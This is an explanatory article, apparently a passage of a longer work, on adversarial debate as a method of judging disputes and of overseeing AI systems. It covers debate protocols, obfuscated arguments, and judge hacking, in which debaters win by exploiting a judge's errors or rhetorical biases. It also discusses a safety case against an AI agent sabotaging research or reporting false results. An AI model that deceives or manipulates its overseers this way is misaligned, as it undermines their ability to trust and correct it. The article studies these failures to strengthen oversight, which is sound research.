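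Mazur's defence is more limited. He granted that all human discourse involves some evaluation, but wanted to remove only the blatant kind, where people who favour different policies produce different "facts". He thought that values all sides share, or that are too subtle to affect a decision, do no harm. That is reasonable if the aim is to give two opposed camps facts they can both use, but it is less reassuring to someone outside both camps who doesn't hold the values they share.

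Another response is to let the judges use their own values. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), Pamuk proposes a court in which scientists defend opposite policies, such as a strict or a less strict lockdown, and question one another. A jury of randomly chosen citizens then picks one of the two policies, using both what it has heard and its own political beliefs, without claiming to be neutral about values. Gavi's *Could ‘Science Courts’ help build public trust?* describes a University of Minnesota course in which students have argued before juries of local volunteers since 2018. One juror trusted the students because they seemed impartial.

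In the 1970s, educational researchers assessed public programmes with a method called *adversary evaluation*, which also assumed that no evaluator is objective and no evaluation is free of values. Two teams agree on the issues, collect a shared body of evidence, and argue for and against the programme before a neutral party. In one version, the teams begin by gathering concerns from everyone the programme affects, then drop any that nobody disputes. This saves time but could discard an assumption that both teams share.

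In 1977 the researchers Popham and Carlson objected to judged debate because one team might be better at arguing, the judges could be wrong, and the process cost too much. Gregg Jackson defended the method against most of their criticisms, but accepted that framing the issues was difficult. The method has since gone out of favour.

### How much evidence is enough

Even if everyone agreed on the questions, a judge would still have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to answer them. As Rudner and Douglas argued, how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. One of Mazur's factual questions was whether the chemicals at Love Canal had made local people ill. Suppose two judges both think it 70% likely. One requires 95% before saying yes because a false alarm would ruin a company, and the other requires 50% because a missed danger would leave families exposed. They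 would give opposite verdicts on a factual question despite agreeing about the evidence.

The judge can state the threshold, for example "I think the claim is 70% likely, and I required 95%." A reader who would require only 50% can then reverse the verdict, and a debater can challenge the 95%, which would otherwise have been a hidden assumption of the judge's.

In a simple case, anyone can calculate what a threshold for acting implies about the relative harm of false alarms and missed dangers. Let *p* be the probability that the chemicals are dangerous, *F* the harm from a false alarm, and *M* the harm from a missed danger. Acting is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected harm is (1 − *p*)*F*. Doing nothing has an expected harm of *pM*, so acting is better when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a missed danger is nine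 times as bad, the threshold is 10%. People living near Love Canal might want to know if a judge requires 95% before acting, because that threshold treats a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a missed danger.

Stating a threshold makes a verdict on the facts conditional on it, but this doesn't fully answer the objection. As Rudner pointed out, settling on 70% also means deciding that the evidence for that figure is good enough. The threshold also doesn't cover earlier choices, such as which illnesses to count. And judges may not know what threshold they are using, especially if nobody asks them before the verdict.

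### A judge with adjustable values

Software makes it easier to require judges to state their standards in advance. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) presents CHAL, a debate system designed for questions without a known answer. Its debaters are language models with assigned philosophical outlooks. Each keeps a list of its definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims, and rates the strength of each item from 0 to 1. No claim may be rated higher than the weakest item it depends on, so a debater who weakens an opponent's assumption can also weaken the claims that depend on it.

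Another language model acts as the judge. The user gives it a system of logic, a system of ethics, a weight for each, and a threshold. The two weights add up to 1. The judge scores every challenge and reply for logic and for ethics, then combines the scores using the weights. The side with the higher total wins the exchange if it leads by at least the threshold. Otherwise the exchange is unresolved.

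For example, suppose a challenge scores 0.8 for logic and 0.4 for ethics, the reply scores 0.6 and 0.9, and the threshold for winning is a lead of 0.1. The challenge wins if logic has at least about 86% of the weight, and the reply wins if logic has at most about 57%. Neither wins between those figures. A user could publish these results as a conditional verdict and let readers choose the weights. Hanson's suggestion that debaters agree on a framework beforehand would fix one set of weights for everybody.

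Giovannelli and Kent tested how much the judge's settings matter by having an "Empiricist" and a "Supernaturalist" debate whether free will exists. They ran ten debates of five rounds under each setting. The Empiricist came out ahead when the judge considered only logic and when it balanced logic with an ethics of duty. The Supernaturalist came out ahead with similar arguments when the judge considered only ethics.

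This shows that the judge's values can reverse a result, at least on one question with OpenAI's o4-mini in every role. But whether free will exists is not obviously an ethical question, and it is hard to say what to conclude from a verdict that ignores logic. A question like the car ban, where the debaters agree on the facts but differ in their values, would be a better test.

CHAL's threshold also sets how far one side must outscore the other, rather than how probable a claim must be before the judge accepts it, which is the kind of threshold Rudner had in mind. Explicit settings don't guarantee that the debaters' evidence is sound. In a sample list that Giovannelli and Kent print, the debater cites studies by "Doe et al." and "Doe & Roe", which look like made-up names, and rates their strength at 0.7 or more. None of the 21 objections in the list is about whether these studies exist.

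Giovannelli and Kent acknowledge that a language model has values that no setting controls. These values come from its training text and later training on human feedback. Models often give definite answers to questions that leave people ambivalent. Giving ethics a weight of zero removes the ethics score from the total, but the model's own values can still affect how it scores logic. Giovannelli and Kent therefore don't claim that their judge is neutral. They aim to make its assigned values explicit, so that users can change them and see whether the verdict changes.

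## Debate as a method for overseeing AI systems

The judge of the car debate could have read the traffic study and divided 40 million by 12 in a free afternoon, without any debaters. Scalable oversight concerns questions the judge can't work out alone. An AI system might write a program too long for anyone to read, or use science that its supervisors never learned. Developers often train such systems by having people rate their answers, and people who can't tell which answers are right will reward the ones that look right.

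### The game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested training AI systems to win debates. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge picks the winner. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from helping the other fool the judge.

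Researchers usually call the debaters Alice and Bob, even when both are copies of one AI system. In the paper's example, someone asks where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

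The debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. A debater may also say that the question is too hard, but must then defend that claim, because otherwise saying so would be a safe answer to every question.

To train the system, developers would hold many debates between two copies of it and reward the winner of each, so that both copies improve, much as the program AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. People couldn't judge that many debates, so a model that predicts human verdicts would judge most of them. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

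The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a debater facing a competent opponent does best by telling the truth, and a system that learns to win will learn to be honest. Whether the claim holds for real debaters and judges is an empirical question. In 2018, the evidence for it was mainly a mathematical argument and a small experiment with images.

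Training could go wrong even if the claim is true. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters become honest and, with no lies to catch, forget how to catch them. A debater that starts lying again then wins. They also acknowledge that training a powerful system to be convincing sounds like training it to deceive. But rewarding both debaters for looking honest would be worse, because they could settle on the same lie. Debate guards against this by rewarding each debater for exposing the other's lies, which works only if the opponent is about as capable as the liar. Two copies of one system are equally capable, but they also tend to miss the same things.

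### One path through a tree of arguments

A full comparison of Alaska and Bali would cover prices, beaches, weather and paperwork, with objections to each point and replies to the objections. It would form a tree with a branch for every possible reply. The tree could easily be larger than the Society Library's map of Diablo Canyon, but a debate follows only one path through it.

One path can be good evidence about the rest because the debaters chose it. If Bob had a stronger objection to Alaska than the one he raised, he would have raised it. When his best objection fails, the judge has some reason to think the others would have failed too. Similarly, an amateur who doesn't understand the moves can make a fair guess about which of two Go professionals is stronger from the score of one game between them.

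This reasoning requires that a debater who abandons a line of argument loses. If Alice responds to the case for Bali by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, Bob should win, even if Hawaii is a good answer. One real flaw must also be enough to lose, however many good points come with it. This rule penalizes arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence, so Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each piece. An opponent could then attack a weak piece only if the debater had overstated it.

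The mathematical argument replaces the judge with a computer program, H, which reads the question q and the debaters' statements and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. H must run in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube.

If Alice makes one statement and Bob makes none, she can win when some statement gets H to return 1. If Bob may reply, she needs a statement that gets H to return 1 whatever he says. With more turns, the condition becomes:

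∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

Here ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Alice can choose an opening statement, and then a further statement after each of Bob's replies, so that H returns 1 at the end whatever Bob says. Lorenzen's games used the same standard for validity.

More turns let the same judge handle harder questions:

| Statements in the debate | Questions that perfect play answers correctly | Name of the class |
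|---|---|---|
| None | Those H can answer alone | P |
| One, from Alice | Those where H can check a proof of "yes" | NP |
| Two, one from each | Those where H can check the case for "yes" against the best objection | Σ₂P |
| A number that grows polynomially with the length of the question | Those a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | PSPACE |

The last row is the paper's theorem. PSPACE includes problems such as working out who wins from a given position in Go with a turn limit. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP, which corresponds to supervising a single system by checking its answers. The theorem assumes that debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy for debates with real judges.

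### Counting primes

One of the paper's examples is counting the prime numbers in an enormous range, but the method is easier to follow with the range from 1 to 16, which contains six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice says there are seven. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half whose count he says is wrong. They repeat this on the half he picked until one number is left.

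| Range | Alice's total | Alice's split | True counts | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | Neither is prime | 15 |

The judge now checks whether 15 is prime. It is 3 times 5, so Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but her two figures must add up to a total that is too high, so at least one of them must be too high as well. If she had said six and split it honestly, Bob would have had no false half to pick.

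The judge did four small additions and one division, and never had to count the primes. Because each split halves the range, 20 splits would be enough for a range of a million numbers. Bob has a harder job, since he must know which half is wrong. He can count the primes from 1 to 16, but he could not do so for numbers hundreds of digits long. The theorem avoids that difficulty by assuming he has unlimited computing power.

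### Axioms, values and what stays hidden

Alice's total depended on 15 being prime, a hidden assumption that she didn't state at the start. Bob's choices worked like a series of "Why?" challenges that led to it. Statements that the judge can check without help serve as axioms here. The debate can stop when it reaches one, because the judge no longer needs to trust either debater.

A judge cannot check a value judgment the way they can check that 15 divided by 3 is 5. If Alice and Bob debated the car ban, Bob might narrow the dispute to whether preventing a death is worth 3.33 million euros, which the judge would have to answer from personal values. The theorem treats whatever H returns as correct. Judges who value a prevented death differently are therefore different versions of H, and perfect play can lead them to opposite answers.

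On questions of value, training by debate can at best teach a system what its judges would conclude from their own values after hearing the strongest arguments. That could still be useful, since people often don't know what their values imply. But Irving and colleagues acknowledge that someone could expect debate to work for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They ask whether arguments will move people away from mistaken moral sentiments.

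The game also exposes only the premise that decides the dispute. Alice's total also depended on 11 being prime, but the judge never heard about that premise. In *Writeup*, an account of debate trials at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, and therefore to accept anything both debaters agree on. Like Christiano's rule about unchallenged statements, this lets shared premises go unexamined, even ones the judge would reject.

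Finding one false premise is enough to judge whether an answer is right, but identifying everything that a claim takes for granted would require many debates, with opponents who challenge different things.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the OpenAI trials, people played the debaters and argued about puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The judges found the puzzles confusing. The researchers wanted them to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

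The team solved several problems by changing the rules, but *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported one they could not solve, the *obfuscated argument*. This is a long argument with a flaw that neither its author nor its opponent can locate.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number used to illustrate cryptography. Fast tests can show that such a number is not prime without finding its factors, which is much harder. A dishonest debater who wants to call RSA-2048 prime picks some number X and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but would have to factor RSA-2048 to know which. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen range again, and the debate will almost always end at a range that contains no factor.

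The same trick works with ordinary statements. To defend a false claim F, a debater chooses a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false: the first if A is false, and the second if A is true. The debater then defends each in the same way, using new statements, which gives four assertions, one of them false. After ten rounds, only one of 1,024 assertions is false. In the physics debates, the dishonest debater would choose statements that an honest debater might plausibly have used.

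Judges can't reject every long argument, because honest ones can be long too. In the trials, two honest arguments already had about 30 statements each when the debaters had laid out less than half of the reasoning. The largest disagreement so far was over whether something was about 100% or 96% certain. A dishonest opponent can always say that such an argument contains a mistake that is impossible to locate, which is also what an honest opponent would have to say about an obfuscated argument.

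Obfuscated arguments break the central claim because they are quick to make but can take more computing power to refute than either debater has. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to find even a single flaw, or robust enough that it would be wrong only if it contained many flaws.

The researchers could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, but this was a small set of puzzles, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They also doubted that the RSA-2048 example would fool a judge in practice, because an honest debater could explain that factoring is hard, so failing to find a factor means little.

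The physics arguments were harder to discredit in this way, partly because experts can know things from experience without having reasons that would convince a layperson. Someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems may correctly feel that a certain approach will get messy, but an opponent who keeps asking "Why?" may never reach a premise that the judge can check.

### Questioning copies of a debater

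The OpenAI team had more success with the problem of ambiguity. In one debate about an iceberg with an air bubble in it, a debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with its air. Displacement increases only if it means the ice alone, but an increase would make the water spill over only if it means the ice and air together. The debater could switch meanings depending on which half of the argument was under attack.

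Barnes and colleagues addressed this with *cross-examination*, in which a debater may question copies of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copies can't communicate, and they don't know which part of the argument later came under attack. If they consistently say that "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the honest debater can attack the step from displacement to spilling. If their answers conflict, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

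In the team's sample debate about the number of primes up to 20, the dishonest debater claims that there are two primes "between 5 and 10". This is true only if the range includes 5, but then 5 is counted twice, because it was already counted among the primes up to 5. Under cross-examination, the debater has to say whether the range includes 5.

Cross-examination also helps when a debater denies an unstated commitment. The questions can go to a copy of the debater that hasn't heard the challenge and so has less opportunity to adjust its answer. People can't copy themselves, so the team suggested that a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

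If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the class of questions that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes questions whose proofs may be exponentially long. Cross-examination does not prevent obfuscated arguments, because a debater who doesn't know where the flaw is can answer every question consistently.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption of unlimited computing power. Alice writes out her entire argument in steps that a person could check. Obfuscation fails because Bob has time to check every step. He names one he thinks is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step.

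The method is called *doubly efficient* because it saves effort for both the honest debater and the judge. If the argument has T steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, which is only slightly more than going through the argument once. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. The honest debater has the advantage even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

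Another version of the protocol allows for steps that people disagree about. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps college students learn, and has to leave out any with clear methodological flaws. She estimates that three quarters of people would say one study has such a flaw. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who say the study has such a flaw is close enough to three quarters. She therefore has to predict what people will say, whether or not they are right.

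This version works well only if the final answer is not too sensitive to small changes in people's opinions. If a small change in those opinions can change the probability of the final answer by up to K times as much, the number of human judgments needed grows with the square of K. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked the theorem for this version with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

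The main drawback is that Alice has to produce the whole argument. For a large computer program, she would need to document every part thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version people can check may be far too long to write, even when the AI system's own calculation is short. The debaters would then have to go back to splitting the claim and exploring one branch, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again. In slides about their protocol, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list obfuscated arguments as future work, along with questions that judges systematically get wrong.

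*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, discussed below, is part of a line of work that tries to keep the splitting. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead does without the opponent, giving efficient protocols in which a single AI system proves its answer to the judge. These protocols cover calculations that can tolerate some wrong answers from people, and cases where people's answers follow a convenient algebraic pattern.

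### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw in Alice's claim. Alice, the *prover*, divides her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the *estimator*, states how likely each is to be true. Alice then chooses one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. She gains points in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she has named its direction correctly. At the end, the judge's answer is the final check on Bob's estimates.

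Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten smaller claims that would all have to be true. One of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the 2018 rules, Bob would have to guess, and would be wrong nine times out of ten. Now he can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 10% chance of being the false one, which implies that Alice's main claim is false. Whichever smaller claim she chooses is probably true, so Bob's estimate of 90% is off by only 10 percentage points. If she repeats the trick, his next error will be about 1 point, so she gains very little by obfuscating her argument.

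Bob could also use this tactic against an honest argument by casting a little doubt on each part. Alice therefore needs an argument that survives small doubts, which the paper calls a *stable* one. For example, suppose Alice claims that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. Her claim remains true unless at least a quarter of those favourable studies are wrong. An argument that needs all of 100 statements to be true is much less stable, because one false statement makes it fail.

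The paper proves two guarantees. An honest Alice can win if she has a stable argument and can answer all the smaller questions it raises. An honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, even if her argument is unstable and obfuscated, without needing much more computing power than she has. If Alice is right but has only an unstable argument, she will lose, so the protocol rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones. Long mathematical proofs may be among those rejected, and the paper suggests having a computer check them and keeping debate for less exact questions.

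The method has other limitations. The guarantee for Bob holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still get a particular one wrong. Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, which may make training more difficult. His work also grows exponentially with the number of parts in each split, so Alice can use only a few parts at a time. The definition of stability in the paper's first version caused an error in the main theorem, which a July 2026 revision corrected.

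### Choosing a claim at random

The three researchers who corrected that error then joined Brown-Cohen in designing a simpler protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice splits her claim into smaller ones and states which of them are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small mistakes, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks one of the smaller claims at random, and the debate continues on that one.

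Suppose Alice argues that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the 99 papers on the subject support it, and she says that 66 do. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of those 66 must not really support it, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of picking a bad one at random. If she had said that only 50 of the 99 supported the assumption, a single bad paper would have overturned her claim. Bob might then have to check all 50 to find it, so the rules let him object that the argument is too sensitive.

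The protocol measures sensitivity with ρ (rho), which is about 4 for the 66 papers. For an argument that needs 100 statements to all be true, ρ is 100. If ρ never exceeds an agreed limit and the debate goes through d levels of splitting, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

With a limit of 4 and three levels, the probability of catching the false claim in one debate is 1 in 64. Repeating the debate 300 times would catch it more than 99% of the time and require at most 300 human judgments. Checking every claim could take far longer, because splitting each claim into 99 smaller ones at each of three levels produces 970,299 claims at the bottom.

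Honesty is now each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee applies to every individual question. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only ask humans questions and receive their answers. Any improvement would have to use additional knowledge about how people judge or further structure in the problem.

The protocol still depends on assumptions it does not test. An honest Alice must be able to answer the smaller questions herself, and the judge's final answer counts as correct. Everyone must also agree beforehand on how the smaller claims combine. "Believe what most sound papers support" is one such rule, and it includes a decision about how much evidence is enough. Rudner would presumably have wanted a stricter rule for a possible poison than for a belt buckle. Debaters who accept the rule at the start can't challenge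 it afterward, so they must treat any value judgment in it as an axiom.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) questions a more basic assumption in most of this theory, that AI systems' advantage over people is in computing. Their advantage may come more from having learned facts that people have not. The paper therefore argues that any theory of scalable oversight should centre on learning. This fits the difficulty Barnes and Christiano had with expert intuition, which also came from learning and did not break down neatly into steps.

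### From winning debates to being safe

A theorem about a game does not establish that a particular AI system is safe to use. For that, developers need a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given purpose. In 2025 Irving and three colleagues sketched one based on debate. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. The sketch rests on four claims:

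1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. Being good at the game means that the agent is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest while it is in use.
4. The agent's work can tolerate some errors.

The first claim requires training that explores enough strategies, since an agent that never tries the best arguments won't learn to use them. The third relies on continued training after deployment. The fourth matters because "mostly honest" allows occasional lies, so the case would not cover a job where a single lie could cause a disaster.

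The theory of debate is mainly relevant to the second claim. That claim needs a protocol that prevents obfuscated arguments, and the sketch relied on the prover-estimator protocol, which was then unpublished. The sketch therefore also requires stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the sketch still has many gaps, and worry that debaters could hide information in the way they split up a claim. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that even honest debaters who follow the rules may disclose information they should not.

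The second claim also requires that people, or models that imitate them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that debates end with. Debate makes those questions smaller, but it can't correct the judge's answers to them.

Suppose a judge believes that 91 is prime, an easy mistake because its factors are 7 and 13. Alice and Bob are debating how many primes there are up to 100, and the correct answer is 25. Alice can say 26 and, each time she splits the range, include the extra prime in the count for the part containing 91. Her other counts are correct, so Bob has to challenge that part each time until only 91 is left, and the judge will then rule for Alice. If she honestly says 25, Bob can narrow the debate to 91 and win. Training with this judge would teach the system to answer 26.

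## How a judge's beliefs and biases affect the verdict

A judge who thinks that 91 is prime could have nothing to gain from either answer and no prior opinion about how many primes there are up to 100. Most people would call this judge neutral, but the judge would still give the wrong verdict in every debate that ended on whether 91 is prime.

"Neutral" can mean that a judge has no stake in the result, has no prior opinion about it, or makes no *systematic errors*, mistakes that tend to go the same way each time. A judge can be neutral in one sense but not another. A councillor who owns a car park in the city centre has a stake in Marta and Tom's debate. A traffic engineer with no stake may have already read the study and formed an opinion, quite possibly the right one. Replacing the engineer with someone who has never thought about traffic would remove both the opinion and the knowledge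 behind it.

A tired judge who sometimes adds 21 and 29 incorrectly makes *random* errors, and repeating the debate will usually reveal them. Systematic errors recur when the debate is repeated, so debaters can learn to rely on them. *Judge hacking* means winning by exploiting a judge's errors or biases instead of by being right, as Alice did by putting her extra prime at 91. An AI debater could learn this without planning to deceive, because training rewarded winning arguments. Researchers at Google DeepMind think that training with debate will lead to judge hacking unless something restricts the debaters.

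Errors are harder to define when the question is one of value. A judge who already has a figure for how much preventing a death is worth favours Marta or Tom from the start, and a judge who has none must adopt at least a rough one before naming a winner.

### Rating an argument by its conclusion

*Belief bias* is the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. For example, "All mammals breathe, and dogs breathe, so dogs are mammals" can sound like a good argument, but "All mammals breathe, and trout breathe, so trout are mammals" has the same form and is obviously bad.

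In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (2026), Deans-Browne and Singmann studied belief bias by measuring people's beliefs about eight claims and then asking them to rate the kind of arguments people post on social media about those claims. The ratings depended more on what people already believed than on how good the arguments were. In *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (2026), Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues found a similar pattern among 840 adults in the UK, who rated arguments for or against immigrants as stronger when the arguments matched their own attitudes.

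A judge's prior beliefs should have some influence on the verdict. Suppose a judge gives the claim that the car ban would prevent 12 deaths a year a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 9 to 1 against. Marta then presents evidence that is three times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds against should fall to 3 to 1, which makes the claim 25% likely. The judge still thinks Marta is probably wrong, but has given her evidence its full weight.

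A judge with belief bias would dismiss the evidence as weak *because* it supports an unlikely claim, and would stay near 10%. The judge would then be counting the prior belief twice, as a starting point and again as a reason to ignore the evidence. A judge instructed to decide who argued better shouldn't count the prior belief at all.

Suspicion of surprising conclusions can still protect a judge who can't evaluate the argument. Someone who knows that RSA-2048 is composite is right to reject an obfuscated argument that it is prime, even if they can't find the flaw. But a judge who rejects every unwelcome conclusion this way will learn nothing from debates.

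A judge may also reject a premise that both debaters accept. Marta and Tom agree that the city should adopt a measure only if it is worth its cost. A judge who believes that pedestrians have a right to safe streets regardless of cost rejects that premise, and may side with Marta for a reason she never gave and Tom had no chance to answer.

A judge may disagree with a hidden assumption that neither debater has any reason to challenge. Saying so during the debate exposes that assumption, but if the judge stays silent, the verdict depends on a hidden assumption of the judge's own. Christiano's rule that the judge accepts whatever goes unchallenged would prevent this.

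### Opposed beliefs about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues selected judges from a pool of 650 people. They chose 34 who held mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of those views. The judges assessed factual claims that experts had already checked against scientific articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones.

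In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. The other 448 sessions used *consultancy*, the usual comparison for debate, in which one adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. The adviser defended the right answer in about half of these sessions. Judges gave a verdict before and after every session.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
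|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate clearly beat consultancy for the mainstream judges. For the sceptical judges, its lead of 4.7 points was not statistically significant.

Consultants did the most damage when they argued against a judge who was initially right. Mainstream judges kept the right answer in only 39.5% of those sessions, and sceptical judges in 60.9%. A debate always includes someone defending the right answer, which seems to have protected mainstream judges in particular. They went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

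Before the debates, the two groups were almost equally accurate, so a judge's general outlook on COVID-19 barely predicted whether they were right about a particular claim. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about judges who are firmly wrong about the claim they are judging. When judges were at least 70% confident in a wrong answer, 33.3% switched to the right one after a debate and 41.9% after a consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

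Rahman and colleagues then replaced the people with language models. GPT-4o judging without a persona was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about as often as the people. When the researchers gave it personas that matched the participants' demographics and beliefs about COVID-19, its accuracy rose to 77.3%, or 78.5% when the debaters were also given the persona.

The personas made the model more accurate but did not make it judge more like the people they represented, and the experiment does not establish why. In debates, the model agreed with the matching person 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. Two judges with accuracies of 70.1% and 78.5% would agree on about 61% of true-or-false claims even if their errors were unrelated.

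*Confirmation Bias* (2026) reanalyses earlier research that seemed to show that simple oversight methods succeed. It finds that the human judges probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

### Beliefs about unfamiliar technology

For their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. About half the judges in each condition began with a false general belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is more likely to accept that US policy in the 1970s focused on exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market.

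Each of the 507 participants took part in only one of five conditions. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. Among people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is consistent with 38 of 92 judges answering correctly before the debate and 53 after it. With a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate group started below chance, at 41.3%, so it had more room to improve. Judges who ignored their beliefs and guessed at random would also have risen to about 50%. The final accuracy of 57.6% is therefore a better guide than the size of the gain, and it is not far above chance.

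After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a different claim on the same general topic. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as judges asked about the question they had just heard debated. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. However, 58.4% was not significantly better than chance, and the data don't rule out a gap of more than 13 points between the two groups in either direction.

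Judges' confidence ratings were more clearly useful. When people judged debates alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% of their verdicts were right. Verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75.0% of the time, but made up only 27.6% of the total. A supervisor could accept confident verdicts and send the others for more checking, at least until debaters learn to make judges confident.

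The AI judges had mixed results:

| Judge, with no assigned belief | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for the small model Gemma were statistically significant. The larger models' training data probably included the relevant facts, so a debate could add little and could mislead them if the wrong side argued well.

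The researchers also instructed judge models to hold a false general belief and answer from that perspective, but to revise it if the debate gave them good enough reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 was then right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. Some of the difference between models may come from how they interpreted the instructions, and it is hard to say whether any of them changed its mind.

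### Persuasion by style

People can also give the wrong verdict on a question they had no opinion about. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had language models debate four detective stories. One debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers of the story had found most suspicious.

For each story, the researchers wrote one ordinary debate and sixteen in which one side used a rhetorical trick, for a total of 68 debates. Some debaters tried anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to stay close to whatever they heard first. Others spoke longer, used jargon or committed fallacies. One fallacy was the false dilemma, which depends on the hidden assumption that only two options exist.

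Each of 369 people judged one debate. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). In a debate that would otherwise have split its judges evenly, about 59% would choose the side that used a trick, whether or not that side was right. The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them work.

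Liu and colleagues had also screened the debates by having six language models judge each one. They kept a debate only if the trick moved at least one model towards the side using it and none away, and otherwise generated it again. The 8.6 points therefore come from tricks that had already worked on some judge, and tricks chosen without such a test might have less effect. But the screening is somewhat realistic, because a debater in training also keeps whatever works on its judge.

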